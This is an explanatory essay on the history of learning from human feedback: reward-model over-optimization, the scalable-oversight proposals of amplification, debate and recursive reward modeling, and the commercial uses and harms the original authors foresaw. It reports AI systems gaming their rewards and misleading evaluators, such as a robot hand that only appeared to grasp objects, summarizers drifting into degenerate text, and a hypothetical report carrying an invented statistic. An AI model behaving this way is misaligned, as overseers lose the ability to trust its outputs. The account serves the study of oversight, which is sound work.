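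The critic suggested that labelers could mark individual words instead of choosing between whole summaries. If a model calls Paris the capital of Canada, a labeler could mark "Canada" as the mistake. A choice between whole summaries doesn't record which words were wrong, so RL has to infer them. The suggestion seems right for isolated factual errors, but it would be harder to apply to coverage, where the feedback models improved most, because a labeler can't mark a word that is missing.

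The researchers do not seem to have answered this argument directly, but their paper supports part of it. They described best-of-N sampling as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from best-of-N and from RL to be of similar quality. Someone with a good reward model could therefore get much of the benefit without RL, but would have to generate many summaries for each one kept. RL training takes a lot of compute (about 320 GPU-days for the larger model), but afterwards the policy needs to generate only one summary.

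The researchers also tested the reward model separately. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that other people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. So learning from preferences worked well, regardless of how well the RL part worked. The project's stated aims depend on learning preferences, because both the short-term and the long-term arguments are about optimizing for what people want, and neither requires a particular algorithm.

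### When more optimization makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the model's scores stopped reflecting human preferences. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the Reddit authors' own.

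In this experiment, the summaries first improved and then got worse. The two final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models. The paper also prints samples from a policy with a divergence of 250. One sample summarizes a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, and it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of the samples end with a profane demand for change and the word "pls".

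Those endings seem to exaggerate a feature that the reward model had learned to score highly. Many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers tested this on posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. About two thirds of the time, a later reward model of the same size still scored a summary higher when a pointless "What should I do?" was added. The larger reward model mostly avoided this mistake.

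OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. Further optimization pushed the policy toward text that scored higher than almost any human-written summary, and the reward model had little training data on such text.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero, a summary that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, but it still rises. For quality to fall, there must be another problem, such as larger errors on the unusual text that heavy optimization finds.

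Gao and colleagues also measured the whole curve. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With best-of-N sampling, true quality followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The first coefficient, $\alpha$, measures how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ how fast over-optimization eats into the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. RL gave a curve with a slower decline. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but in their setup the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It helped choose a point on the curve without improving the curve.

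The 2020 team noted that over-optimization also happens with ROUGE. In their experiment, summary quality peaked later and at a higher level when they optimized for a model of human judgment instead of ROUGE, but it still fell with further optimization. This is manageable for the short-term aim, because a team can ask people to compare summaries from several policies and release the best policy. It is a more serious problem for the long-term aim. The researchers could find the peak because people recognized the bad summaries, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be harder to spot.

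### Over-optimization in 2026

The problem remains unsolved. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed.

Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimization either. Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains the policy on people's choices with no separate reward model and no RL, much as the critic of 2020 had wanted. It confirms that preferences can be used without RL. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in such methods, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it can begin before the policy finishes its first pass through the training data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting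 new feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

More comparisons help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting model, measured as KL divergence. If $K$ is small, the policy stays too close to its starting model to use what the comparisons could teach it. If $K$ is much larger than $\ln M$, the extra freedom brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

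Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data by increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises from 2.5 to 3.6, or about 40% for 500 times as much data. A formula based on $\ln M$ alone fitted some of their results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training policies. If the square-root formula holds for human judgments, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would require about a trillion comparisons.

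## A first step towards supervising work that people cannot easily judge

OpenAI warned in 2017 that its method was only as good as the evaluator, and that some policies learn to "trick the evaluators". The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object had moved between the object and the camera. On a flat screen, this can look just like holding the object, so the clips seemed to show successful grasps and training reinforced the trick.

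The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. But they could do this only because they had noticed the problem. Noticing it isn't hard with a robot hand, since anyone can check whether the object moves when the hand does. It is much less clear how anyone would notice errors that readers of a long scientific report couldn't see.

### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

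A year earlier, in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues had named a version of this problem "scalable oversight". The term covers cases where the designer knows the right objective, or can ask someone who does, but can't practically check it often. For an office-cleaning robot, the right objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot could then score well by hiding the mess under a rug, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

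For this problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mainly suggested semi-supervised RL, in which the system sees its true reward only a small part of the time and has to learn almost as well as if it always saw it. One way to do this is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions the rest of the time, which is essentially what the 2017 reward model does. The 2016 paper also proposed Atari games as a test, and said that an effective approach "might be a strong first step towards providing scalable oversight".

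The problem they described was mainly the time people needed to give feedback, since a few hours of inspection would have given the right answer. With the robot hand, people did inspect the video and still got it wrong. Reducing the time feedback takes helps with the first problem but not the second, which researchers turned to in 2018.

### One report, three proposals

Irving and colleagues gave the example of asking an AI system for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Under the 2017 method, a labeler would read two such summaries and choose the better one. That could take days, and most labelers couldn't tell whether the cited studies supported the conclusions. They would probably favor the clearer, more confident one, and RL would then train the system to write clear, confident summaries whether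 or not they were right.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had a similar objection to training on user ratings. They wrote that a system that maximizes reported satisfaction "may maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate people into rating it highly. Two of them had worked on the 2017 paper, and by October 2018 they were warning about what unaided human approval could lead to. The three described some tasks, including economic policy and the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale".

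Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all keep a person as the source of judgment and use AI to help that person. The quantitative easing report can illustrate all three.

### Amplification

In amplification, a person and several copies of an AI system work as a team, and the AI learns to do alone what the team can do together. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described four processes that run at the same time:

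1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing the smaller questions and combining the answers.
3. The imitator and the AI copies answer many more questions without the person.
4. The AI trains on these questions and answers, so that it learns to give the team's answer in one step.

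At first the copies' answers are useless, and the person can answer only simple questions. The AI learns to answer those, and its copies can then help the person answer slightly harder questions, which the AI learns to answer in turn. The person and the copies together should always be a little better than the AI alone, so they can keep teaching it.

For the quantitative easing report, the original question might be "What is the most serious error in this report?" The person could ask which claims the conclusion depends on, and then whether the evidence supports each one. A question about evidence might lead to questions about what a study measured and when. Nobody has to read all 100 pages, because the person looks only at the parts they need. If every question splits into five, four rounds produce 625 simple questions, but the person handles only one split at a time.

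In the 2018 experiments, the AI learned to copy the team's answers, without a reward model. The authors suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the team and training the AI to maximize it. The person and the AI copies would together compare two drafts of the report, and a reward model would learn from their choices. This would be much the same as the 2017 method, except that the judge would be better informed.

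The experiments used five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-written program took the person's place. Amplification learned the puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It used tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the process can be stable without an outside source of correct answers. The authors acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, as they would have to for the quantitative easing report.

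### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a contest between two AI systems instead of a team. Both systems receive the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained to win as often as possible.

On the question about quantitative easing, each system would write a 100-page report, and the judge would read neither in full. One system might point to a table on page 40 of its opponent's report and object that the study behind it ended before the policy began. The opponent would then have to defend the table or lose. They would continue until they reached something the judge could check, such as the dates on the study's first page. The systems can show the judge small parts of the reports, but the proposal works only if they can't fake what they show.

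A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If a full check of the report would involve 625 simple questions, four levels down, a debate covers one path of four steps. The opponent chooses the path, and a strong opponent will choose the weakest point, so a report that survives the attack is probably sound elsewhere too. This depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

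They used the example of counting primes to show how much a weak judge could settle. In a small version of their example, a system claims that there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It also has to say how many are below 512. If it gives the correct number, 97, it is claiming 83 for the upper half, which has only 75. The opponent points to the upper half, and the first system has to divide that claim in the same way. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, far too many for anyone to count, the same procedure takes 100 halvings.

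Irving and colleagues generalized the comparison using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They compared imitation learning to P, the problems a computer can solve quickly. They put the 2017 method at the next level, NP, where solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. Debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They stressed that this was only an analogy. Real systems don't play perfectly, and human judges don't check a step as reliably as a program does.

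People don't have time to judge every debate, so the proposal would train a reward model, as in the 2017 paper, to predict their verdicts and decide most debates. The authors expected judging to be easier than debating, so the reward model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Researchers could check its verdicts by having people judge the same debates.

The paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two AI systems competed to convince a program that could see only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, the debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A visible pixel is beyond dispute, unlike most claims in a report on monetary policy. Leike and colleagues later asked whether telling the truth would still be the easier strategy when statements are hard to check, and whether people could fairly judge debaters who were better than them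 at persuasion and deception.

### Recursive reward modeling

The proposal from Leike and colleagues builds most directly on RLHF:

1. Train a first AI system by reward modeling on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Let that system help people judge a harder task, and train a second system on their judgments.
3. Use the second system to help people judge a still harder task, and so on.

One system might learn to find the passage that a report cites and assess whether it supports the report's claim. A labeler can judge that work by reading a page or two. Other systems could learn to check the arithmetic or summarize the argument. Labelers would then use these systems' notes to compare two complete reports, and their choices would train a reward model for the system that writes reports. Leike and colleagues gave a similar example, in which one system runs experiments and writes a research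 paper while another helps the user review it. They pointed out that peer reviewers already judge papers they could not easily have written.

Leike and colleagues considered this a form of amplification in which reward modeling replaces imitation. They identified two ways it could go wrong. The first is that the helpers may miss an aspect of the task that matters. If no helper checks whether the report omits unfavorable studies, the system writing it is free to omit them. They suggested training one system to propose a list of things to check and another to identify what the list omits.

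The second is that errors might build up from one level to the next. Suppose each of five levels passes on a correct judgment 95% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes. Then only $0.95^5$, or 77%, would come through correctly. Training might instead correct itself, for example if several helpers look for one another's errors. The authors left open which would happen. They thought that if the errors stayed within bounds, one could argue one level at a time that the whole chain was aligned, as in a mathematical proof by induction.

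| Proposal | What the person does | Where human preferences come in | Test in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Splits questions and combines the AI's answers | A reward model could learn from the team's judgments | Five kinds of puzzle, with a program in the person's place |
| Debate | Decides who won | A reward model learns to predict the verdicts | Digit images, with a program as judge |
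| Recursive reward modeling | Judges work with help from earlier systems | Every system in the chain has a reward model | None |

### Two assumptions and a disclaimer

Leike and colleagues based their proposal on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people can work out what others want, and that neural networks had already learned concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visible difference between cats and dogs. They admitted that networks do badly on data unlike their training examples and that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool them, but they didn't think this contradicted the assumption.

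The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Recursion depends on this, because helping to evaluate a task has to be simpler than the task itself. As support, they cited the widespread belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

They measured "easier" by the labor, effort or number of insights a task requires. Judging the robot hand was very easy by that measure, since it took only a glance at a video, but the judgment was wrong. The proposal depends on a stronger assumption, that people can judge an outcome *correctly* with less effort than it takes to produce it. The comparison with P and NP obscures this difference, because a check in complexity theory is always right.

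"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" presents a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale, and does not guarantee that it will. It describes the exploitation of errors in the reward model as "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. It also says that any alignment method that fails to keep up with more capable systems "can only serve as a stopgap". On that view, RLHF without assistance for the human evaluators would be a stopgap once tasks became too hard for people to judge.

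### When the authors called it a stepping stone

The published record does not show that the 2017 team built RLHF to make debate and amplification possible, though it supports a weaker claim.

| Date | Source | How the authors described the connection |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Learning from scarce rewards might be a first step towards scalable oversight |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | A step towards practical uses of deep RL, with no mention of debate or amplification |
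| June 2017 | OpenAI, blog post | A step towards safe AI systems, again with no mention of either |
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | A reward model of the 2017 kind would judge most debates |
| October 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | Later versions of amplification would probably learn a reward function |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Reward modeling is the building block of the recursive scheme |
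| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Human preferences for language are a step towards scalable reward learning |
| September 2019 | OpenAI, blog post | Reward learning for language is a step towards debate and amplification |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | One approach to harder tasks is to train AI systems that help people evaluate |

The general idea is therefore older than the 2017 experiments. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote the 2016 paper, and its passage on semi-supervised RL drew heavily on an informal essay that one of its six co-authors had already written. But that passage concerned evaluations that take too many resources to repeat, and it didn't propose debates or teams of AI copies.

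The 2018 papers made the technical connection, since all three had a place for a learned reward. (The debate paper's current text cites the amplification paper from October, so it was revised after May and some of its wording may date from then.) But debate could use a reward model without researchers having worked on reward models partly for the sake of debate. Ziegler and colleagues said something close to that stronger claim by September 2019 at the latest, when they named all three proposals in the safety case for their work on language and called that work a step in that direction.

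Their 2019 claim should be taken seriously as a statement of purpose, since three of them had also written the debate paper. It would be misleading, though, to quote it as the reason for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips two years earlier. Those experiments may well have had the same long-term purpose, but the 2017 paper and OpenAI's post gave a broader one.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues said they were "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. They cited the amplification paper for the idea of training AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately, and most of them tried the idea a year later.

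### Summarizing whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to novels and other books. Six of its seven authors had worked on the 2020 summarization paper. The seventh, Jan Leike, had since moved to OpenAI and managed the team with Christiano. The paper used "scalable oversight" for any task that is hard to supervise because it takes too long or needs specialist knowledge, a broader meaning than the term had in 2016.

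A program cut each book into sections, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarized each one. The program then joined several summaries, and the same model summarized the result. This was repeated until one summary covered the whole book, which took three rounds of joining for books of hundreds of thousands of words. The program also gave the model summaries of earlier parts of the book as context.

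Labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team used their choices to train a reward model and a policy, much as it had in 2020. At the higher levels, labelers worked from the model's summaries of the parts, so they could judge a summary of several chapters without reading them. This is close to recursive reward modeling, because the model's earlier work helped people judge its later work. It is simpler than amplification in one important way, because a fixed program divided the task, so no person or AI had to work out which questions to ask.

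Having people read every book would have made each example more than 50 times as expensive. The model produced plausible summaries of entire books, and about 5% of them matched human-written summaries in quality. The others often left out important details or missed the broader context. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir from the model trained only by imitation digresses to introduce someone called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to policy in the Middle East. The best summary from the model trained with RL stays on the events of his presidency but omits his life before it.

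The study also gives a little evidence on whether errors build up. The researchers generally found that more training on the lowest level led to better-rated summaries one level up, although they didn't measure this systematically. That is encouraging, but it also means that weak summaries at the bottom hold back everything above them. If the summary of chapter 12 omits a murder, a labeler comparing two summaries of chapters 10 to 20 cannot know that both should mention it. The structure does make mistakes easier to trace, because a person can follow a doubtful claim down through the summaries to the original text.

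Wu and colleagues called their approach practical for difficult tasks with long documents. That seems fair when the difficulty is the time it takes to judge the work. An ordinary reader can understand a book, and anyone who doubts a summary can read the book. The study provides much less evidence about tasks where careful reading isn't enough, and the authors said it was still unclear how many natural tasks people can break into parts at all. Their example of a harder task was a research report on ways to fight climate change. Choosing the right questions for that report requires a good deal of knowledge about climate policy, whereas a program can cut a novel into sections without understanding it.

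### Debate theory up to 2026

Much of the later work on debate has been mathematical, and Irving has continued to take part in it. His 2018 result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might be able to win in principle but need far more computation than any real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras studied debates in which the honest side has to work within a time limit.

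They treated a debate as a game with a verifier, $V$, that accepts or rejects a statement. The first player argues for the statement and the second against it, and their expected payoffs are

$$\Pr[V = 1] \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \Pr[V = 1]$$

where $V = 1$ means that the verifier accepts. If a suitable debate protocol exists and the statement is true, the first player has a strategy that wins with at least some fixed probability, whatever the second player does, and can carry it out within the time limit. If that probability is two thirds, for example, the honest player expects at least $2/3$ and the opponent at most $1/3$. Arguing for the correct answer therefore pays better, which the authors offered as a reason to think that training on such games is safe. Training still has to find the winning strategy, and the existence of a strategy doesn't guarantee that it will.

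In 2025, the same three researchers published a paper on obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that its flaw is too hard to find. Such arguments seriously threaten the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. A report on quantitative easing could contain one bad assumption hidden in a model with hundreds of equations, and an honest opponent might be sure that the conclusion was wrong without being able to find the error. Irving and five co-authors continued this work in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

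The foundations of debate are still disputed. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026) argues that the 2018 paper mentioned the competitive side of debate only briefly and never analyzed it as a game, and that the 2025 version requires someone to observe a state of the world that is supposed to be hidden. If that is right, the 2025 version assumes access to the fact that the debate should help the judge discover. The November paper sets out to analyze the game between superintelligent debaters.

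Eight years after the first proposal, researchers were still working out when honest debaters have the advantage, even with idealized players. Their proofs can rule out badly designed debates and suggest better ones, but only experiments with people can measure how often a tired labeler would pick the right side in an argument about bond purchases.

### From tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot

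All the language experiments of 2019 and 2020 used tasks that people could judge. Success on those tasks gives the larger project limited support, because each of the three proposals would probably need a model that learns accurately from human choices. If reward models had failed on short Reddit summaries, there would have been little point in trying them on debates. Recursive reward modeling also starts with tasks that people can judge, so results on such tasks apply directly to its first level.

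Conclusions about the levels above are harder to draw, because the researchers relied on human judgment to find their mistakes, including the copied summaries of 2019 and the over-optimized ones of 2020. On a task that nobody can judge, the reward model would learn the same kinds of error and nobody would know to correct them.

Suppose two reports on quantitative easing are identical except that one includes an invented statistic that makes its argument look stronger, and labelers who don't know the statistic is invented choose that report 62% of the time. Under the 2017 formula, the reward model will learn to score the dishonest report about 0.5 higher, and collecting a million more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. For the model to score the honest report higher, assistance would have to get labelers to choose it more than half the time.

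Now suppose that an AI helper exposes the invention in a share $p$ of the comparisons, and that labelers then choose the honest report 95% of the time. Overall, the honest report wins

$$0.38(1 - p) + 0.95p$$

of the comparisons. This is more than half once $p$ exceeds about 0.21. The helper can therefore miss the problem almost four times out of five and still reverse the reward, provided that the reward model can learn to recognize invented statistics. This is a good argument for assisted evaluation, since it means that the helpers don't have to be perfect.

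The argument applies to only one kind of flaw at a time. If the helper catches invented statistics but never notices missing studies, RL will favor reports that leave studies out. A helper can also make things worse by raising false objections that labelers believe.

Some evidence suggests that training on easier material carries over to harder material. The 2020 summarizer, trained with feedback on Reddit posts, also did well on news, and Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on only the first part of each book's tree of summaries could produce the rest. *EnsemW2S* (2024) describes a more direct attempt. The researchers trained weak models only on data with human-level labels, then combined them to supervise a stronger model. They reported significant improvements, including on data unlike the training examples.

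Results like these have to rely on stand-in tasks that somebody can already judge, because researchers can't report that a model improved on "superhuman-level" questions without knowing the answers. A method that fails such a test probably won't work on harder tasks either, but one that passes might still fail where no answers exist. For a report on economic policy, the nearest thing to an answer may be what happens to the economy over the following years, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had already warned that such feedback is very slow to learn from.

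## Practical and commercial uses the authors foresaw

The creators of RLHF wrote far more about goals and safety than about products, but between 2017 and 2020 they named about twenty possible uses. Most of these are weak evidence of what anyone planned to build. The egg-scrambling robot, for example, illustrates why goals are hard to program, and the statement that the method could work for translation is only a proposal. The record contains one offer of human feedback to paying customers, in a single clause of an OpenAI announcement from June 2020.

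### From robots to tech support in 2017

The only household uses in the 2017 paper are robots that clean a table or scramble an egg, and both are illustrative examples. Christiano and colleagues ended by calling their result a step towards "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks", without naming any. OpenAI's post doesn't mention any commercial use. DeepMind's post mentions healthcare and climate change, but as hopes for AI in general.

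According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei said the results were limited to very simple environments, but that the method could help with tasks where a reward is hard to quantify, such as driving, organizing events, writing and tech support. Three of these four tasks depend mostly on language, but the system had so far learned only from clips of games and simulated robots.

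The same article warned that everyday tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback than a backflip, and that this could be expensive. It doesn't attribute the warning to either research team, so this may be the reporter's own reasoning. But it fits DeepMind's statement that the number of comparisons had to fall before the method could work on real-world problems.

Amodei suggested two ways to reduce the labor. One was semi-supervised learning, which also uses examples that nobody has labeled. The other was to collect more informative feedback by letting people describe what they want or point to the part of the screen that shows good behavior. A choice between two draft emails conveys at most one bit. A comment such as "the second one gives away the client's address" takes a few seconds to write and conveys much more, so the system doesn't have to infer what was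 wrong from hundreds of other choices.

### Ordering food and running a business

In their 2018 reward modeling paper, Leike and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal of machine learning research was to go beyond games and improve people's lives. They wanted machine learning to help with tasks ranging from simple ones, such as ordering food or answering emails, to complex ones, such as software engineering or running a business.

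They thought RL was general enough to cover "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". The system would see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, as an office worker does. They meant that these tasks could be described as RL problems, which leaves open whether training would succeed. Unlike an Atari game, an inbox has no built-in score to use as a reward, so reward modeling was meant to supply one.

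Leike and colleagues used other applications to illustrate difficulties. A personal assistant might send an email it should never write, and a cooking robot might use poisonous ingredients. A system that chooses music has fewer opportunities to do damage than one that cleans a room. They also imagined training a system to write fantasy novels, but judging the novels would take too long. If a novel takes eight hours to read, comparing 5,500 pairs of novels, the number of comparisons the 2017 team collected for an Atari game, would take 88,000 hours. They proposed helper systems that would summarize the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop, so that the user wouldn't have to read everything.

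In DeepMind's announcement of the paper, the researchers said they hoped for systems that learn from their users' feedback, in "narrow, simpler domains in the near term" and in more abstract ones later (quoted in Vika, 2018, *New safety research agenda*). They gave no dates and mentioned no products.

### Making aligned training cost no more

Leike and colleagues required a solution to the alignment problem to be "economical", meaning that aligned systems should cost no more to train and perform no worse than systems trained in other ways. They wanted to remove the incentive to build unaligned systems.

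Suppose two companies sell email assistants, and one spends 20% more on training so that its assistant respects what users want. If customers can't see the difference before they buy, the other company can charge less and take the market. Appealing to the companies' sense of responsibility might not prevent this, but a way to train such an assistant at no extra cost would. Christiano and colleagues had expressed a similar hope in 2017, that learning a task from human preferences would eventually be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward. Leike, Martic and Legg worked on both papers.

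Besides saving labor, reward modeling keeps the reward model separate from the policy, which the 2018 authors thought might help it meet this requirement. When RL improves, developers can replace the policy with a more capable one, so a company wouldn't have to give up alignment to use the latest algorithm.

They also judged rival approaches on cost and performance, even those that looked safer in some respects. They thought imitation learning was unlikely to stay competitive. They said that systems trained to maximize only the immediate reward might be better aligned, but would perform worse because they couldn't plan ahead. They expected a third approach, imitating an expert's reasoning step by step, to be easier to interpret and trust than their own, but possibly not competitive.

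An economical use could still be expensive. To show what existing data might offer, Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost $50 million, assuming 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film and pay of $10 an hour. By comparison, the labels for an Atari game had cost about $36.

The argument is most convincing for tasks that have no usable reward. A company can't train an assistant to write tactful emails by maximizing word count, so human feedback may be the cheapest method that works. The argument is weaker when a crude proxy already makes money. A video site collects clicks for free and earns revenue from them, so it would have an incentive to keep optimizing for clicks instead of using a reward model trained on people's considered preferences, even if training cost the same either way.

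The 2018 paper contains a partial answer in its discussion of "safety certificates", evidence meant to convince outsiders that a system is trustworthy, such as a score on a secret test held by a third party. The authors thought certificates could reduce competitive pressure and show compliance with regulations. In the example of the two email assistants, a certificate would let customers see what the extra 20% had paid for.

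### Dialogue in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues named dialogue in their conclusion as a particularly relevant task for human feedback. One reason was that a long conversation gives a model trained only by imitation more chances to drift from its training data. For example, if each reply has a 2% chance of sending the conversation off course, about a third of 20-reply conversations will go wrong.

Dialogue was already an established research topic when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI named it as a use, and others were trying similar methods. Ziegler and colleagues cited Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who had trained a dialogue system on preferences that people revealed indirectly as they chatted, and Sanghyun Yi and co-authors, who had learned rewards for dialogue from people. Braden Hancock and co-authors had asked users what a chatbot should have said instead.

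OpenAI's post about GPT-2 uses the phrase "machines talking to humans" to describe a research goal, though the phrase can look like a forecast of ChatGPT. Neither the post nor the paper mentions customers.

### Human feedback in OpenAI's first product

Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported that OpenAI launched its first commercial product on 11 June 2020. It was an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive text back. The models came from the GPT-3 family, the successor to GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) said customers could try the API on "virtually any English language task".

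A customer could show the model a few examples of a task in the text it sent. According to the announcement, further training could improve the results, using either a dataset of examples from the customer or "human feedback provided by users or labelers". For example, a shop that wanted product descriptions in its own style could, in principle, have its staff choose between drafts.

The announcement is the clearest evidence of a commercial use for the method before the summarization paper, which came out three months later. It is very brief and doesn't explain how customers would give feedback. It presents feedback as a way to improve "specific tasks", not as the reason the product works. Its mention of users is notable because the 2017, 2019 and 2020 experiments relied on contractors and the researchers themselves.

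OpenAI said that selling access to its models would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and would help it learn what goes wrong when people use AI in the real world. It also said it could cut off customers who misused the models, which it couldn't do after publishing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the API as an enterprise product and listed content generation, translation and sentiment analysis among its uses.

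The paper that introduced GPT-3, published two weeks before the API, also mentions learning from people. Its authors, who included Amodei, Ziegler and several others from the human feedback projects, expected that training models only to predict text would eventually reach its limits. They listed learning the objective from humans as one promising addition, citing the 2019 work on GPT-2. They also wrote that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better understood as pursuing goals than as making predictions. The paper comes close to connecting human feedback with assistants, but it presents this as a direction for research.

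### The list of September 2020

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods could apply to any task where people can compare samples, and named dialogue, machine translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music generation. In these tasks, people can often choose between two results they couldn't easily have produced. For example, a listener can tell which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural without knowing anything about acoustics. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to matter most for long samples, for the same reason Ziegler and colleagues had given about dialogue.

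The listed uses differ in how easily people can compare outputs. A bilingual reader can compare two translations of a sentence in a few seconds. Comparing answers to a question may be just as quick, but in its post OpenAI also anticipated questions whose answers would take a lot of research to verify. Comparing those answers would be slow without help from other tools.

The paper's discussion of broader impacts also mentions recommendations and driving. It proposes improving YouTube's recommendations, and uses driving only to illustrate the danger of imitating people. Amodei had named driving as a possible application in 2017, but neither source explains how to train a car by trial and error without accidents.

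### Human feedback or a larger model

OpenAI made the most direct commercial argument in these documents in its summarization post. It argued that human feedback was "more cost-effective than simply scaling up" when a model has to do one particular job well. As evidence, it cited a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, that had beaten a supervised model with 12 billion.

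A rough example shows how the argument could work in dollars, a comparison the post doesn't make. Suppose the labeling took 3,000 hours at the US minimum wage of $7.25, for a total of $21,750, which is probably too low. Running the smaller model takes about a ninth of the computation of the larger one. If the larger model costs one cent per summary, the smaller model saves about 0.9 cents, and the savings cover the labeling cost after about 2.4 million summaries. The break-even point would come sooner if a company would otherwise have to train the larger model from scratch, and later if it had to pay for the RL training and the researchers' time.

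The restriction to particular jobs matters because a company with fifty different tasks might need fifty sets of labels, while a single larger model could improve at all of them. The good results on news articles suggest that some of the labels would help with other tasks, but the post tested only summarization. Good demonstrations, which OpenAI hadn't tried, might have been even cheaper.

Human feedback also benefited from scale. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. With 64,000 comparisons already collected, doubling them again would have taken thousands more hours of labeling for the smaller of the two gains. The results support combining human feedback with larger models at least as strongly as they support choosing feedback over size.

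### The harms they expected

Stiennon and colleagues warned that the method would also help people with bad intentions. Someone could train a language model to be more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, to make people dependent on the technology, or to produce large amounts of toxic text aimed at particular individuals. They saw "few obvious solutions" for preventing these uses.

The risk arises because the reward model learns whatever the labelers are told to prefer. An operator who asks them to pick the more persuasive of two messages will get a policy trained to persuade. The 2019 style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons, so anyone with a capable language model could do this at little expense.

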